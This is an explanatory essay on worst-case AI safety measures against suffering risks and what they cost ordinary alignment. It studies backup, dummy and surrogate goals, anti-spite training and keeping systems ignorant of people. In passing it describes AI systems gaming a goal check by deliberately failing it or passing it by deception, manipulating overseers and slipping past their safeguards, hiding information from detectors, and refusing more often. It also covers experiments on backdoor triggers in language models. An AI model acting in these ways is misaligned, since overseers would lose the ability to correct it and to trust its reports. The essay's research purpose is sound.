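# What worst-case AI safety measures cost ordinary alignment and capability

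## Worst-case safety measures and what they can cost

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Most researchers who fear that alignment will fail worry about extinction. A system far more capable than people, pursuing a goal nobody intended, could kill everyone as a side effect. A much smaller group worries about futures it considers worse than extinction, in which huge numbers of people or other beings survive in misery. This group wants developers to build advanced AI so that, if alignment fails, the result is at least not one of these futures. Doing so may make AI harder to align or less capable, and researchers disagree about how much.

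Many people already judge some fates to be worse than death, and Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that a civilisation could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to leave their beds as worse than dying, and they point to people who choose euthanasia where the law allows it. They then use a deliberately crude scoring system in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a life that never happens as 0. If the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones, the total is negative, which is worse than the score of 0 for an empty world.

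Researchers usually use the term "suffering risks", or "s-risks", and sometimes "hyperexistential risks". Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as the risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They accept that an outcome can meet this definition without being worse than extinction on every view. Suppose a future civilisation fills many galaxies and nearly everyone in it is happy, but a tiny fraction live in torment. Their suffering could vastly exceed all past suffering on Earth, yet a classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might prefer that future to an empty universe. Classical utilitarians rank a future below extinction only when suffering outweighs happiness across all the lives that will ever be lived.

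### How an AI could fail, and how badly

A misaligned AI could have almost any goal, and most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. The standard example is a system that turns all available matter into paperclips. This would kill everyone, but the goal doesn't require anyone to suffer. Other outcomes could be far worse, and some could happen even if the AI is aligned. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) divides the bad outcomes into three types.

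In what he calls "controlled AI gone bad", the builders get the system they wanted, but their goals are bad. For example, a group bent on punishing outsiders might build the first superintelligent AI, which would then carry out the punishment. Better alignment techniques do not prevent this outcome and could even help bring it about.

A near miss occurs when careful people try to give an AI good goals and get them almost right, but the remaining error ruins the result. Gloor imagines a goal that describes human-like beings and the conditions that are supposed to be good for them. Because of a programming mistake or an overlooked loophole, the conditions are in fact wretched, and the AI starts filling the universe with these beings. A similar but harmless error has already occurred. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes a language model that OpenAI meant to train to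 avoid text that people rated poorly. A bug trained the model to seek out that text instead. Researchers call this a sign flip because a plus has replaced a minus. The episode shows that competent engineers make such mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether one could go unnoticed in a system powerful enough for the consequences to matter.

The remaining type, uncontrolled AI, has goals its creators never intended. Gloor expects the suffering to come from what the AI builds to pursue those goals. It might run its factories and space colonies with worker programs that can suffer, if that were the most efficient way to make them work, and it would have no reason to care. This is speculative, and Gloor himself says it is unclear whether such workers would perform best if they sometimes suffered. He still infers from it that a modest goal could lead to more suffering than a greedy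 one. An AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip could put almost all its resources into machinery and simulations, whereas one that wants as many paperclips as possible would have little to spare for them.

DiGiovanni instead classifies suffering by how it arises: as a by-product, through an agent's deliberate action, or because nobody intervenes to prevent it, as with wild animals. The deliberate cases include threats, which Gloor's scheme mentions only in passing. An AI in conflict with another AI might threaten to create suffering, and might carry out the threat, even if it has no desire to be cruel. A well-aligned AI is also vulnerable to such threats, because an adversary who knows that it cares about people can threaten to harm them.

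### Worst-case safety and fail-safe design

Some of these outcomes follow from failed alignment and some do not, so the measures against them fall into overlapping groups. Most later work relies on a distinction that Tobias Baumann, who writes on reducing s-risks, drew in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018). He describes alignment as the problem of designing AI that reliably pursues human values, and worst-case AI safety as the problem of designing AI that reliably avoids s-risks. He limits worst-case AI safety to technical work, which excludes treaties against arms races and campaigns for more humane values, though these may serve the same end.

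Fail-safe design addresses only cases where alignment has already failed, and aims to make the failure comparatively benign. Baumann borrows the term from engineering, and in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* he contrasts two ways of protecting a critical system. A hospital can install a second generator, which keeps the power on, or a sprinkler, which is a fail-safe because it limits the damage if a fire starts.

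A measure can reduce the risk of vast suffering without being a fail-safe, and a fail-safe need not target vast suffering. Protecting a perfectly aligned AI against blackmail reduces the risk of vast suffering, but it doesn't make alignment failures any safer. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* addresses the concern that flawed training will teach language models to chase high scores by illegitimate means. It proposes steering that tendency into a contained and fairly harmless desire for reward, so that it does not grow into something more dangerous. This is a fail-safe in the full sense, but it mainly guards against an AI that seeks lasting power, a disaster that need not involve suffering. Writers use these terms loosely, including Baumann, whose list of focus areas introduces worst-case safety with what is really the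 definition of a fail-safe.

### The main measures

Six technical proposals come up again and again:

- Less knowledge of people: developers keep the system from acquiring a human model, that is, a picture of human preferences, judgement or behaviour, so that neither a bug nor an enemy can put that picture to use.
- Bounded goals: developers put a ceiling on the system's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a finite penalty for causing suffering can outweigh everything else.
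- Backup goals: a simpler and more cautious goal takes over if the main one fails a safety check.
- Harmless test goals: researchers test early systems on goals that would do little damage if a system unexpectedly escaped.
- Surrogate goals: the system gets an extra goal, such as stopping other people from burning their money, whose job is to draw threats away from what its owners care about.
- Training against malevolent traits: developers adjust the training so that it does not favour spite, sadism or a taste for punishment.

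Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known case for the first of these proposals in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), where they asked the field to put more work into safety methods that function without human models. Backup goals and test goals appear in Gloor's 2016 report, but he later lost confidence in much of it. In a comment under Baumann's introduction, he called most of its ideas inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He preferred research on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals.

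According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named them a year later, and Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar idea independently. In a recent proposal related to bounded goals, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends making AI systems cautious about gambling for resources. A misaligned but cautious system might then accept payment for cooperating when it would otherwise have tried to rebel.

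Worst-case safety work has most recently targeted malevolent traits. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. It suggests changes to ordinary training, such as not selecting agents for how far they outscore their rivals. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity that studies how to prevent s-risks from AI, has since moved this work to language models. The motive, according to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, is that cruel people with power cause great suffering, and a powerful AI with a similar disposition could produce something worse than the loss of everything valuable.

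Nobody has shown that any of the six measures would keep working inside a highly capable system whose alignment had failed, and Baumann warns that many or all of the ideas on his list may prove infeasible. One can still ask how much they would harm ordinary alignment and capability before knowing how well they work.

### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious drawback is that the system becomes less useful, because it does its work less well or people find less work for it to do. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used a simple prompt to give the language model Claude 3 Opus a surrogate goal. Its scores on standard tests dropped, mostly, it seems, because it refused more questions. Their more elaborate methods had little or no such effect, so the loss depends on how developers carry out the measure as well as on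 which measure they choose.

A measure can also weaken value learning or oversight. Value learning means training a system to infer what people want from their choices, statements or ratings. Oversight means people checking a system's outputs or reasoning and correcting it. Both give the system a great deal of information about people, which some worst-case measures would withhold. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that human modelling is part of the basic setup of debate, a form of oversight in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. They think some of the technical results might carry over if an algorithm replaced the judge, but people would then no longer be doing the oversight. Unlike lost usefulness, weaker oversight could make the failure the measure was meant to prevent more likely.

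Research time spent making alignment failures less harmful could have been spent preventing them, and this loss doesn't show up in the finished system. The sums are small so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) sought $400,000 for its 2026 plans, partly to hire one to three empirical researchers for its work on the traits of AI models. These researchers might otherwise have worked on alignment in general. How much the two kinds of work compete is unclear, since the Center expects in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious traits would also reduce extinction risk.

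Finally, a measure against one danger can increase another. Sotala and Gloor warn that if an AI had a backup goal of reducing suffering, rival AIs would have a reason to create suffering to coerce it. Training against spite may have a milder form of this problem, because an AI that never retaliates could be easier to exploit. Macé and colleagues doubted that this would make the training harmful on balance, because rivals would first have to notice the change and believe in it.

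Even a modest drawback can determine whether anyone adopts a safety measure. A fail-safe burdens its developer whether or not alignment fails, but helps only if it does. DiGiovanni notes that companies racing to build the first general AI have an incentive to neglect precautions against improbable disasters when those precautions don't improve average performance on commercially useful tasks. Baumann also thinks there is unlikely to be a commercial reason to guard against s-risks. Sotala and Gloor expect that if a measure lowered the risk of vast suffering but raised the risk of extinction, some moral views would favour it and others would oppose it. They recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, which almost everyone could support.

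The main dispute is whether enough such measures exist. Baumann is optimistic, as Gloor was in 2016. Baumann thinks strong tradeoffs with alignment are unlikely because people will be designing these systems from scratch, and Gloor's report described fail-safe measures as at worst "unobjectionable" from nearly every moral standpoint. Kumar and Garrabrant take a middle position. They acknowledge that a system without human models would be harder to use and instruct, but they still want researchers to pursue it, though they do not claim that their arguments settle the matter. Their critics think this gives up too much, since people could hardly supervise a system without teaching it something about themselves, and supervision may prevent more harm than keeping the system ignorant of people.

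This disagreement is partly about facts, namely how much ability a model loses when developers withhold knowledge from it, and whether an AI that has learned human values is closer to the worst outcomes than one that has not. It is also partly about design, mainly what is lost by putting a ceiling on a utility function. The rest is about whether a small number of researchers would do more good working on ordinary alignment.

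## The view that the measures cost almost nothing

The optimists start from how much has to go right for alignment to succeed. Gloor lists four conditions for a flourishing future with little suffering. The right group must build the AI that gets ahead of all the others, know how to give it good values, and have a satisfactory account of what good values are. The group may also need to get decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) right and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. A mistake at any of these points can spoil the result. Avoiding vast suffering takes much less, because an enormous range of outcomes would do, including some that are terrible in other ways. Gloor concludes that it is "easier to avoid a subset of outcomes" than to aim for "one highly specific outcome".

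Baumann agrees in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that avoiding the worst cases may be easier than full alignment, especially if human values are complex and easy to get slightly wrong. But he notes that the hard part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave, in which case preventing a few outcomes would be nearly as hard as full alignment. DiGiovanni also thinks avoiding the worst cases may be easier, but calls this unclear. Even if all three are right, a measure that is easy to implement can still make an AI less capable or harder to align.

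Gloor's claim that fail-safe measures are at worst "unobjectionable" from nearly every moral standpoint is more directly about cost. A fail-safe matters only once control has failed. Someone who hopes for a flourishing future has already lost it by then, and has no reason to mind if the remaining future contains less suffering. The argument holds only if the measure doesn't interfere while things are going well. It also doesn't cover every measure that reduces suffering. In a footnote, Gloor considers a well-controlled AI that aims to create as much happiness as possible but makes concessions to people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He guesses, without a calculation, that it could avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause as a by-product while giving up no more than, say, 15 per cent of the happy lives it could simulate. A classical utilitarian might well object to losing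 so many happy lives.

Baumann makes a more ambitious argument, that strong tradeoffs are unlikely because people design AI from scratch. Designers can include precautions from the beginning, and he hopes for AI that people control and that also has many safeguards against suffering. But some properties are incompatible in any design, such as having a great deal of knowledge about people and having none. Developers also have less control than "from scratch" suggests, because they train modern systems rather than writing out their goals. Macé and colleagues, who want to influence goals through training, say they find it very unclear how a misaligned AI's goals would depend on people's design choices. How strong the tradeoffs are therefore has to be worked out for each measure, and much depends on whether the tradeoff arises all the time, only when alignment fails, or only when someone makes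 a threat.

### A goal to fall back on

In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann credits Oesterheld with a version of the backup goal for an AI that has an explicit utility function. The backup function puts more weight on preventing the worst outcomes and could, for example, make the AI averse to risk. The AI would then prefer a guaranteed moderate gain to a gamble with a somewhat higher average payoff, and would have more reason to compromise with rivals than to fight them.

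The designers can write both goals into a single utility function, which equals U₁, the main goal, when that goal passes the check and U₂, the backup, when it does not. Baumann's reason for combining them is that an AI would normally have an incentive to remove a separate mechanism that interferes with its goal. If the switch is part of the goal, the AI may have no such incentive.

As long as the main goal passes the check, the backup requires only the work of designing it. Value is lost when the check raises a false alarm and rejects a sound main goal. Baumann concedes that a backup could be safer but "suboptimal". The expected loss is the probability that the main goal is sound, times the probability that the check rejects it anyway, times the share of value lost by switching. Suppose the main goal has an even chance of being sound, the false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, and the backup achieves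 half as much. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5, or half a per cent of what a sound main goal would achieve. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the proposal seems to sacrifice little.

The expected loss would be larger if the check ran repeatedly and any alarm triggered a permanent switch. Suppose the check runs every day and gives a false alarm one time in a thousand. The chance of at least one false alarm within a thousand days is then about 63 per cent and, with the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss rises to about 16 per cent. Designers could make the switch reversible, but a powerful AI with a bad main goal might then find a way to switch back.

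Another problem arises if the AI can influence the check. Suppose it expects a score of 0.6 from pursuing its main goal and 0.9 from the backup, because the backup is modest and easy to satisfy. It then has a reason to fail the check on purpose. If the scores are reversed, it has a reason to pass the check by deception. Writing both goals into one function removes these incentives only if the AI cannot affect the check or the designers have balanced the two scores.

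Gloor foresaw the difficulty of triggering the backup correctly, and also of choosing criteria that people with different values could all accept. A check that rejected any future with a large amount of suffering would reject even mostly happy galaxies, which a classical utilitarian prefers to an empty universe. For that person, the backup would be a serious loss even if it worked as intended.

The closest thing to a measurement of how much these measures harm ordinary performance comes from work on language models, which have no explicit utility function to switch. In *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025), a talk about work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Julian Stastny described teaching a model a less harmful second choice in case it fails to make the best one. His team began with a toy version. They trained GPT-3.5 to reply "MEOW MEOW MEOW" in capitals whenever a trigger appeared, as a stand-in for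 hidden bad behaviour. Then they trained it, without the trigger, to answer everything in lower case. When the trigger returned, one version of the model still misbehaved, but about half the time it now did so in lower case. As a side effect, the model also answered ordinary requests in lower case.

The main experiment was designed to avoid such side effects. The team trained three open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to refuse dangerous requests normally but answer them helpfully when the trigger appeared. Next, without showing the trigger, they trained the models on a ranking of responses to dangerous requests, with refusals best, useless answers second and useful answers worst. They also rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests to keep the models generally helpful. Ordinary safety training, which only taught the models to refuse, barely changed their behavior when the trigger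 returned. Training on the ranking greatly reduced the most harmful answers, though some remained.

Stastny reported no big drop on two standard tests, MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning and MT-Bench for conversation. The models refused dangerous requests somewhat less often, because the training sometimes favoured a useless answer over a useful one and so encouraged answering. The additional answers were almost never useful, but he wanted AI companies to test for this thoroughly before adopting the method.

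It is less clear what the training achieved. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a control in which the second choice was just an odd kind of refusal, such as one in German. Stastny said his team saw at once that this would also work well, because training a model on text it would rarely produce can change its behaviour very widely. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from disrupting the bad behaviour rather than from teaching the model a second choice that would persist in a more capable system.

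### A harmless goal for test runs

Gloor's "dummy goals" protect against a different accident, in which an early prototype suddenly becomes far more capable than its developers expected. He wanted a goal that is easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to measure progress towards general intelligence, and likely to lead to a decent outcome if the prototype escapes. Developers would give this goal to every early system they test, but not to the finished product.

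The loss occurs in every test run, whether or not anything escapes, but it can be tiny. If researchers only want to know how well a system plans or solves puzzles, one goal may work as well as another. But a goal simple enough to be harmless may be too simple to test much. Baumann says the test environment must be complex enough to reveal what an advanced system can do. He also suggests arranging it so that an unsafe AI would not model other minds, partly because modeling them would help it extort people. Such tests could show little about how well a system persuades, cooperates or understands what a user means. Developers would then release systems without checking abilities that customers value and overseers most need to know about.

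The loss for alignment could be larger still. Developers who want to know whether a system has learned the values they intended must at some point try to teach it those values and observe the result. Good behaviour with a dummy goal is only indirect evidence of how the system would behave with its real one. Developers therefore lose least by using the measure in early tests of raw ability. Gloor also had early tests in mind, when researchers think a sudden leap very unlikely, and he recognised that a project not already worried about safety would be hard to interest. He warned that several other proposals in his report must not speed up AI development. The same concern applies here, because a goal that lets researchers track their progress towards general intelligence is a benchmark, and benchmarks speed up progress.

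Gloor's later verdict of "clumsy" presumably covers both the backup goal and the dummy goal. For similar reasons, he disliked many of the ideas in Baumann's *Focus areas*. He objected that the measures did not fit the most promising ways of aligning AI, not that they would be expensive. This makes the claim that they cost little much less informative, because a measure that nobody can add to a real system costs that system nothing but also protects no one. He also came to favour research on using AI safely for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would make the world much safer, before anyone has fully specified human values. This research is closer to ordinary alignment work than to a separate layer of precautions.

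### A goal that draws threats away

The idea of surrogate goals survived Gloor's change of mind. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and that Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice adds a new goal to her utility function, a strong desire to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. She now maximises U + V, where U is her old goals and V is the new one. Bob can threaten to make the sphere, and Alice will take this as seriously as a threat to her life. She may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere instead of killing her.

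When nobody is making threats, caring about the spheres should interfere very little with Alice's other goals, because platinum spheres of that size don't normally occur and she never has to use resources to prevent them. Baumann also describes a dormant version, in which Alice cares about the sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat. This removes the remaining interference but requires a reliable way to detect threats, which can be hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining, where one side also says what it will withhold if the other refuses.

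Surrogate goals also leave Bob no worse off, since he keeps the same chance of getting Alice's money. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In bargaining, it is safe if nobody needs to predict how the negotiation would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a bribe to make Bob go away would have to match what he expected to gain from threatening, whereas a surrogate goal needs no such estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, which summarises a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues, describes a related result. If every agent adopts certain strategies, each is guaranteed an outcome at least as good as the trade it likes least, so none suffers the losses of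 a fight. Each agent plausibly has its own reason to adopt these strategies, but the agents must be sufficiently transparent to one another. That condition could be a disadvantage, because an agent whose workings are open to rivals finds it harder to keep secrets.

The main risk to the owner comes from choosing the wrong surrogate goal. Making platinum spheres is legal, unlike murder, so Bob might threaten Alice more often than before, and she would lose more money. If the sphere is instead much harder to produce than the original harm, people who profit from threats become worse off. Baumann worries that they might then punish Alice for adopting the new goal by attacking what she really cares about. The ideal surrogate goal makes threats neither more nor less attractive, but this is hard to achieve because the price of platinum changes and some people can obtain it more easily than others.

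Hidden information makes the balance harder to strike. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* counts it as one of two key obstacles, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) focuses on what only the threatener knows, such as how badly carrying out each threat would damage his reputation. Alice can't adjust her surrogate goal to account for damage she doesn't know about. Bob may also prefer the original threat because a threat to kill Alice frightens her relatives too, while a threat to make her sphere frightens only her.

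Some failures are harmless. If Bob doesn't believe that Alice cares about the sphere, he threatens her life as he would have done anyway. Baumann points out that she still has her original goal and is no worse off. Yudkowsky rejected a similar device because he thought an agent would not want to keep it, but Baumann thinks designers could overcome this. The surrogate goal itself thus has its largest drawbacks under threat, and only if it is badly matched to the goal it protects.

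Oesterheld and colleagues measured how well surrogate goals work in language models. With the help of GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent firm threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. A method succeeds if the model gives in to both threats equally often. They tried a simple prompt, fine-tuning (additional training on examples) and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, one call to the model detects whether the text contains a money-burning threat, another translates it into the ordinary threat, and a third, which never sees the surrogate goal, decides how to respond. A fourth variant used additional training to improve the translation.

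To test whether the new goal affected behaviour when there was no threat, the researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn for some other reason and a model could prevent it. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10 when it did not, which the researchers considered unacceptable for most uses. A surrogate goal therefore has a small but measurable effect outside threats, and the size of that effect varies several-fold with the method.

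The effects on general ability were smaller still, except with the simple prompt. The researchers used ten questions from each of 57 subjects in the MMLU knowledge test, ten from each of 35 categories of mathematics problems, and 164 programming problems. The simple prompt lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores but did not lower those of GPT-4, which is similarly capable, so greater capability does not guarantee a smaller loss. However, the prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more often to say whether it agreed with statements in a test of attitudes. With so few questions, these tests could miss a loss of a point or two. They also leave out running costs. The three-step procedure checks every request for a threat, so the developer pays for at least one additional call to the model per request.

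The tests were also limited in scope. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse. In practice, a business owner might answer a smear campaign with advertisements, but a threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response. A threat may also affect a third party whom the surrogate threat would not. Oesterheld and colleagues expect both complications to make surrogate goals harder to implement. Their results are for a simple version in older models, and they make no claim about advanced agents in long negotiations.

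### Training against spite

The cost of training against spite comes during development, long before anyone knows whether alignment has failed. Macé and colleagues think AI systems could become spiteful in several ways. A reputation for spite can be useful, because others give in to an agent that will accept losses to hurt them. Training that rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its rivals also rewards it for harming them. An agent that learns from human examples may copy people's taste for revenge. Spite may also result from training that generalises in ways nobody intended.

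The authors suggest changes to training for each cause and call them "potentially low-cost". Some probably are, such as telling the people who provide examples not to retaliate for its own sake. Others could cause a greater loss of skills. The authors suggest replacing zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills without encouraging spite, which works only if such tasks exist. They make an exception where the change would interfere with debate, an oversight method that is a contest by design, so they recognise a possible conflict with oversight.

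They also suggest removing games like Chicken, in which a firm stance by one player gives the other a reason to back down. An AI that will negotiate on its owner's behalf may need practice in such situations. Developers will want it to punish cheating sometimes, and Macé and colleagues say researchers still lack good tests for telling justified punishment from spite. They also list as unsolved the problem of showing that reducing spite doesn't significantly harm a system's competitiveness. "Low-cost" is therefore their expectation, and they report no experiment that tests it.

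Their best argument that the measure does little harm concerns the danger that others will exploit a less spiteful AI. They expect the measure to matter mainly when alignment fails. In that case the AI that gets worse deals is a misaligned one, and people lose little if its rivals take advantage of it. If alignment succeeds, it would presumably have removed the spite anyway. This is persuasive for pure malice but weaker for the willingness to retaliate, which an aligned AI might rightly keep as a deterrent and which careless training could remove along with the spite. They themselves judge the work only "moderately more likely" to do good than harm.

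They also propose filtering the data from which an AI learns to imitate people. Removing examples of revenge might prevent the AI from copying them, but the same examples help it recognise when a person is about to take revenge. As developers filter out more human behaviour, the system learns less about people, and the filtering becomes more than a small correction to training.

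## The view that early systems should know little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant think a system's ignorance of people, which most developers would count as a loss, could also be a benefit. Most of their reasons apply even to someone who doesn't worry about outcomes worse than extinction.

The argument rests on a distinction between people's actual preferences, which are what they would want after proper reflection, and their judgements, which are quicker and cruder. For example, someone might approve a plan because it looks fine given the information and time they have. A human model captures the judgements. A system trained on many yes-or-no verdicts learns what people approve of, and it will aim for approval even where that differs from what they actually prefer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody aims at it.

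### A design that only looks good

In the main example, developers want an AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They aren't sure the system is safe, but they are confident enough to try it. They run it in isolation on data about an invented city, then on data about a much stranger one, to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable, and the system supports them with arguments and figures. Should the developers now run it on the real city and start building?

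Kumar and Garrabrant think the risk that a system will produce designs that only look good depends heavily on whether it has a model of humans. A system that knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about the people who will judge its work is unlikely to produce a design that looks good but isn't. If it has also learned what the judges approve of, it can aim directly at their approval, and a bad design that looks good is often easier to produce than a good one.

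An invented example shows how much a system's knowledge of its judges could matter. Suppose 30 per cent of the designs a system might produce are good, and judges approve 90 per cent of good designs. If the system knows nothing about the judges, they might approve only 10 per cent of its bad designs. An approved design is then good with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 per cent. If the system knows how to please them, they might approve 80 per cent of its bad designs. The probability then falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33 per cent, which is barely above the 30 per cent for designs nobody has judged.

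A system that understands people may design better transit to begin with, because it knows what passengers want. But if judges approve 80 per cent of its bad designs, about 77 per cent of all its designs would have to be good for their approval to justify the same confidence. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is about how far people can trust the check, which leaves open that a system could do better work while making the check less reliable.

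The system could also err the other way and make excellent designs that the judges dislike, but the developers would reject those designs. They have no measure of quality apart from their own judgement, so the errors that get through are the ones that please them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. Her mark still reflects her knowledge to some extent, but the higher it is, the less you can infer from it about what she knows.

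They say the developers lose an independent audit, and they describe the loss in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. If a judge is equally likely to approve or reject a design, her verdict has one bit of uncertainty. Outputs that let someone predict her verdict perfectly would have one bit of mutual information with it.

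Kumar and Garrabrant claim that human modelling raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement that checks them. But even the outputs of a system that had never encountered a person would share some information with that judgement, because good designs tend to win approval. The harmful part is the information they share for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a judge's bias towards tidy charts.

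Keeping the system ignorant of people doesn't entirely remove the problem. When developers notice a strange or flawed design, they reject it, adjust the system and try again. After enough rounds, they may be left with a version whose faults they have missed. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation because the selection happens outside the system. With a human model, the selection is "in-loop" because the system itself searches for whatever its model predicts people will rate highly. They worry much more about in-loop selection because it happens more often. A team might reject a few dozen versions by hand, while a system could consult its model of people millions of times.

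All of this concerns ordinary alignment failure. A more powerful system that fooled people in this way might take control of far more than a railway, but the audit argument does not imply that the result would be worse than extinction.

### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

The concern about the worst outcomes starts from a more mundane worry, that researchers might have a complete theory of how to align an AI and still implement it wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant think of the systems that such errors could produce as neighbours of the intended design, and they want all the near neighbours to be safe. A bug changes how a system's behaviour depends on what it knows. If the system knows a great deal about human preferences, its faulty behaviour may depend on those preferences too, which they consider more dangerous than faults that have nothing to do with people.

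Developers might intend to give a system one limited task but fail so badly that it pursues some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer this objective to be abstract, such as solving puzzles, which, like making paperclips, need not involve suffering. If the objective were to satisfy human wants, a sign flip like the one in OpenAI's language model could make the system pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

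Kumar and Garrabrant also count threats against a well-aligned system among the risks from bugs, because they see such threats as security failures. A surrogate goal would redirect these threats, whereas a system with no knowledge of human values could not be threatened in this way, though its owners would remain as vulnerable to threats as before.

Even a system that works as intended might cause suffering inside itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds that exist as computations "mind crime". A system might create and discard models of people in order to predict them, and a sufficiently detailed model might share whatever makes a person matter morally, including the capacity to feel pain. If this happened often enough, it could amount to vast suffering. Kumar and Garrabrant note that the argument relies on the further claim that modelling human preferences makes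 a system more likely to simulate something human-like.

Kumar and Garrabrant give two more reasons, both about ordinary loss of control. The first is that a system doing something its makers would disapprove of might manipulate them or get around their safeguards. It might break into computers they think are secure, hide its activity or talk them out of interfering, and all of this would be easier if it could predict their mistakes and the loopholes they would overlook. The second is that a system might come to contain an agent nobody intended. Predicting what a goal-directed reasoner will do can turn into a search through possible reasoners, and the search may find one with goals of its own. Because people are goal-directed, a system that predicts them well seems more exposed to this, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk is small.

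Threats, simulated minds and bugs in encoded values bear on the worst outcomes, while weaker audits, manipulation and unintended agents bear on ordinary failure. Baumann and Gloor argue that their fail-safes have little downside because they mostly do nothing unless something goes wrong. Ignorance of people lacks that advantage because it affects the system all the time, but it might offset part of its downside by making ordinary alignment easier. Kumar and Garrabrant do not estimate the size of either effect, and they report no experiments.

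### Telling modelling from manipulating

Two years later, Garrabrant thought the 2019 argument had left out its strongest reason. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the edited transcript of a conversation he had in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted that the approach was promising.

The 2019 post described human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", which suggests that a system doing one might slip into the other. Garrabrant still believed this, but he had come to care more about whether overseers who can partly see a system's internal workings can tell which of the two it is doing. A system working out how to explain a physics result to its overseer and a system working out how to mislead him must both represent what he believes and how he will react to different sentences. They differ in purpose, and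 that difference may be very hard to detect in the computation. A system that thinks only about superconductors need not represent the overseer at all.

Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight in general. He guessed that after perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a model is trying to manipulate people or honestly taking part in a method like amplification, in which developers repeatedly train an AI to learn from human experts who have AI helpers. Developers can draw the line less precisely if they forbid all thinking about people than if they forbid only manipulation, because thinking about people differs more from thinking about physics than manipulation does from honest participation.

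Nobody has a test for that line either. Garrabrant offered mutual information only as a guide to intuition, because it is intractable to compute and presupposes a probability distribution that nobody has specified. He wanted what he called "logical mutual information", but admitted that nobody yet knows what it means. He gave credit scoring as a rough parallel, where developers can check whether the last layer of a model reveals an applicant's race and then train the model until it does not. Overseers would need a much better version of this for thoughts about people. A model may also respond to such training by hiding the information from the detector while continuing to use it.

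On this account, overseers who could verify that a system wasn't thinking about people could stop it as soon as it began to, before alignment had failed in any way that mattered, so the measure is hardly a fail-safe. People who expect other kinds of oversight to fail would see the most benefit in it, but Shah was considerably more hopeful about other oversight.

Garrabrant also acknowledged a safety drawback. Developers need some way to make a system reason well. If people teach it through process feedback (judgements of how the system reached its answers as well as of the answers), they reveal a good deal about themselves, even when the task is pure physics. Otherwise, developers need something like evolution, which tries many ways of reasoning and keeps whatever works, and the resulting system may reason in ways that no person understands. Garrabrant thought these risks too different in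 kind to compare directly. At one point he suggested that teaching by people might be riskier, then retreated to the weaker claim that researchers should study both.

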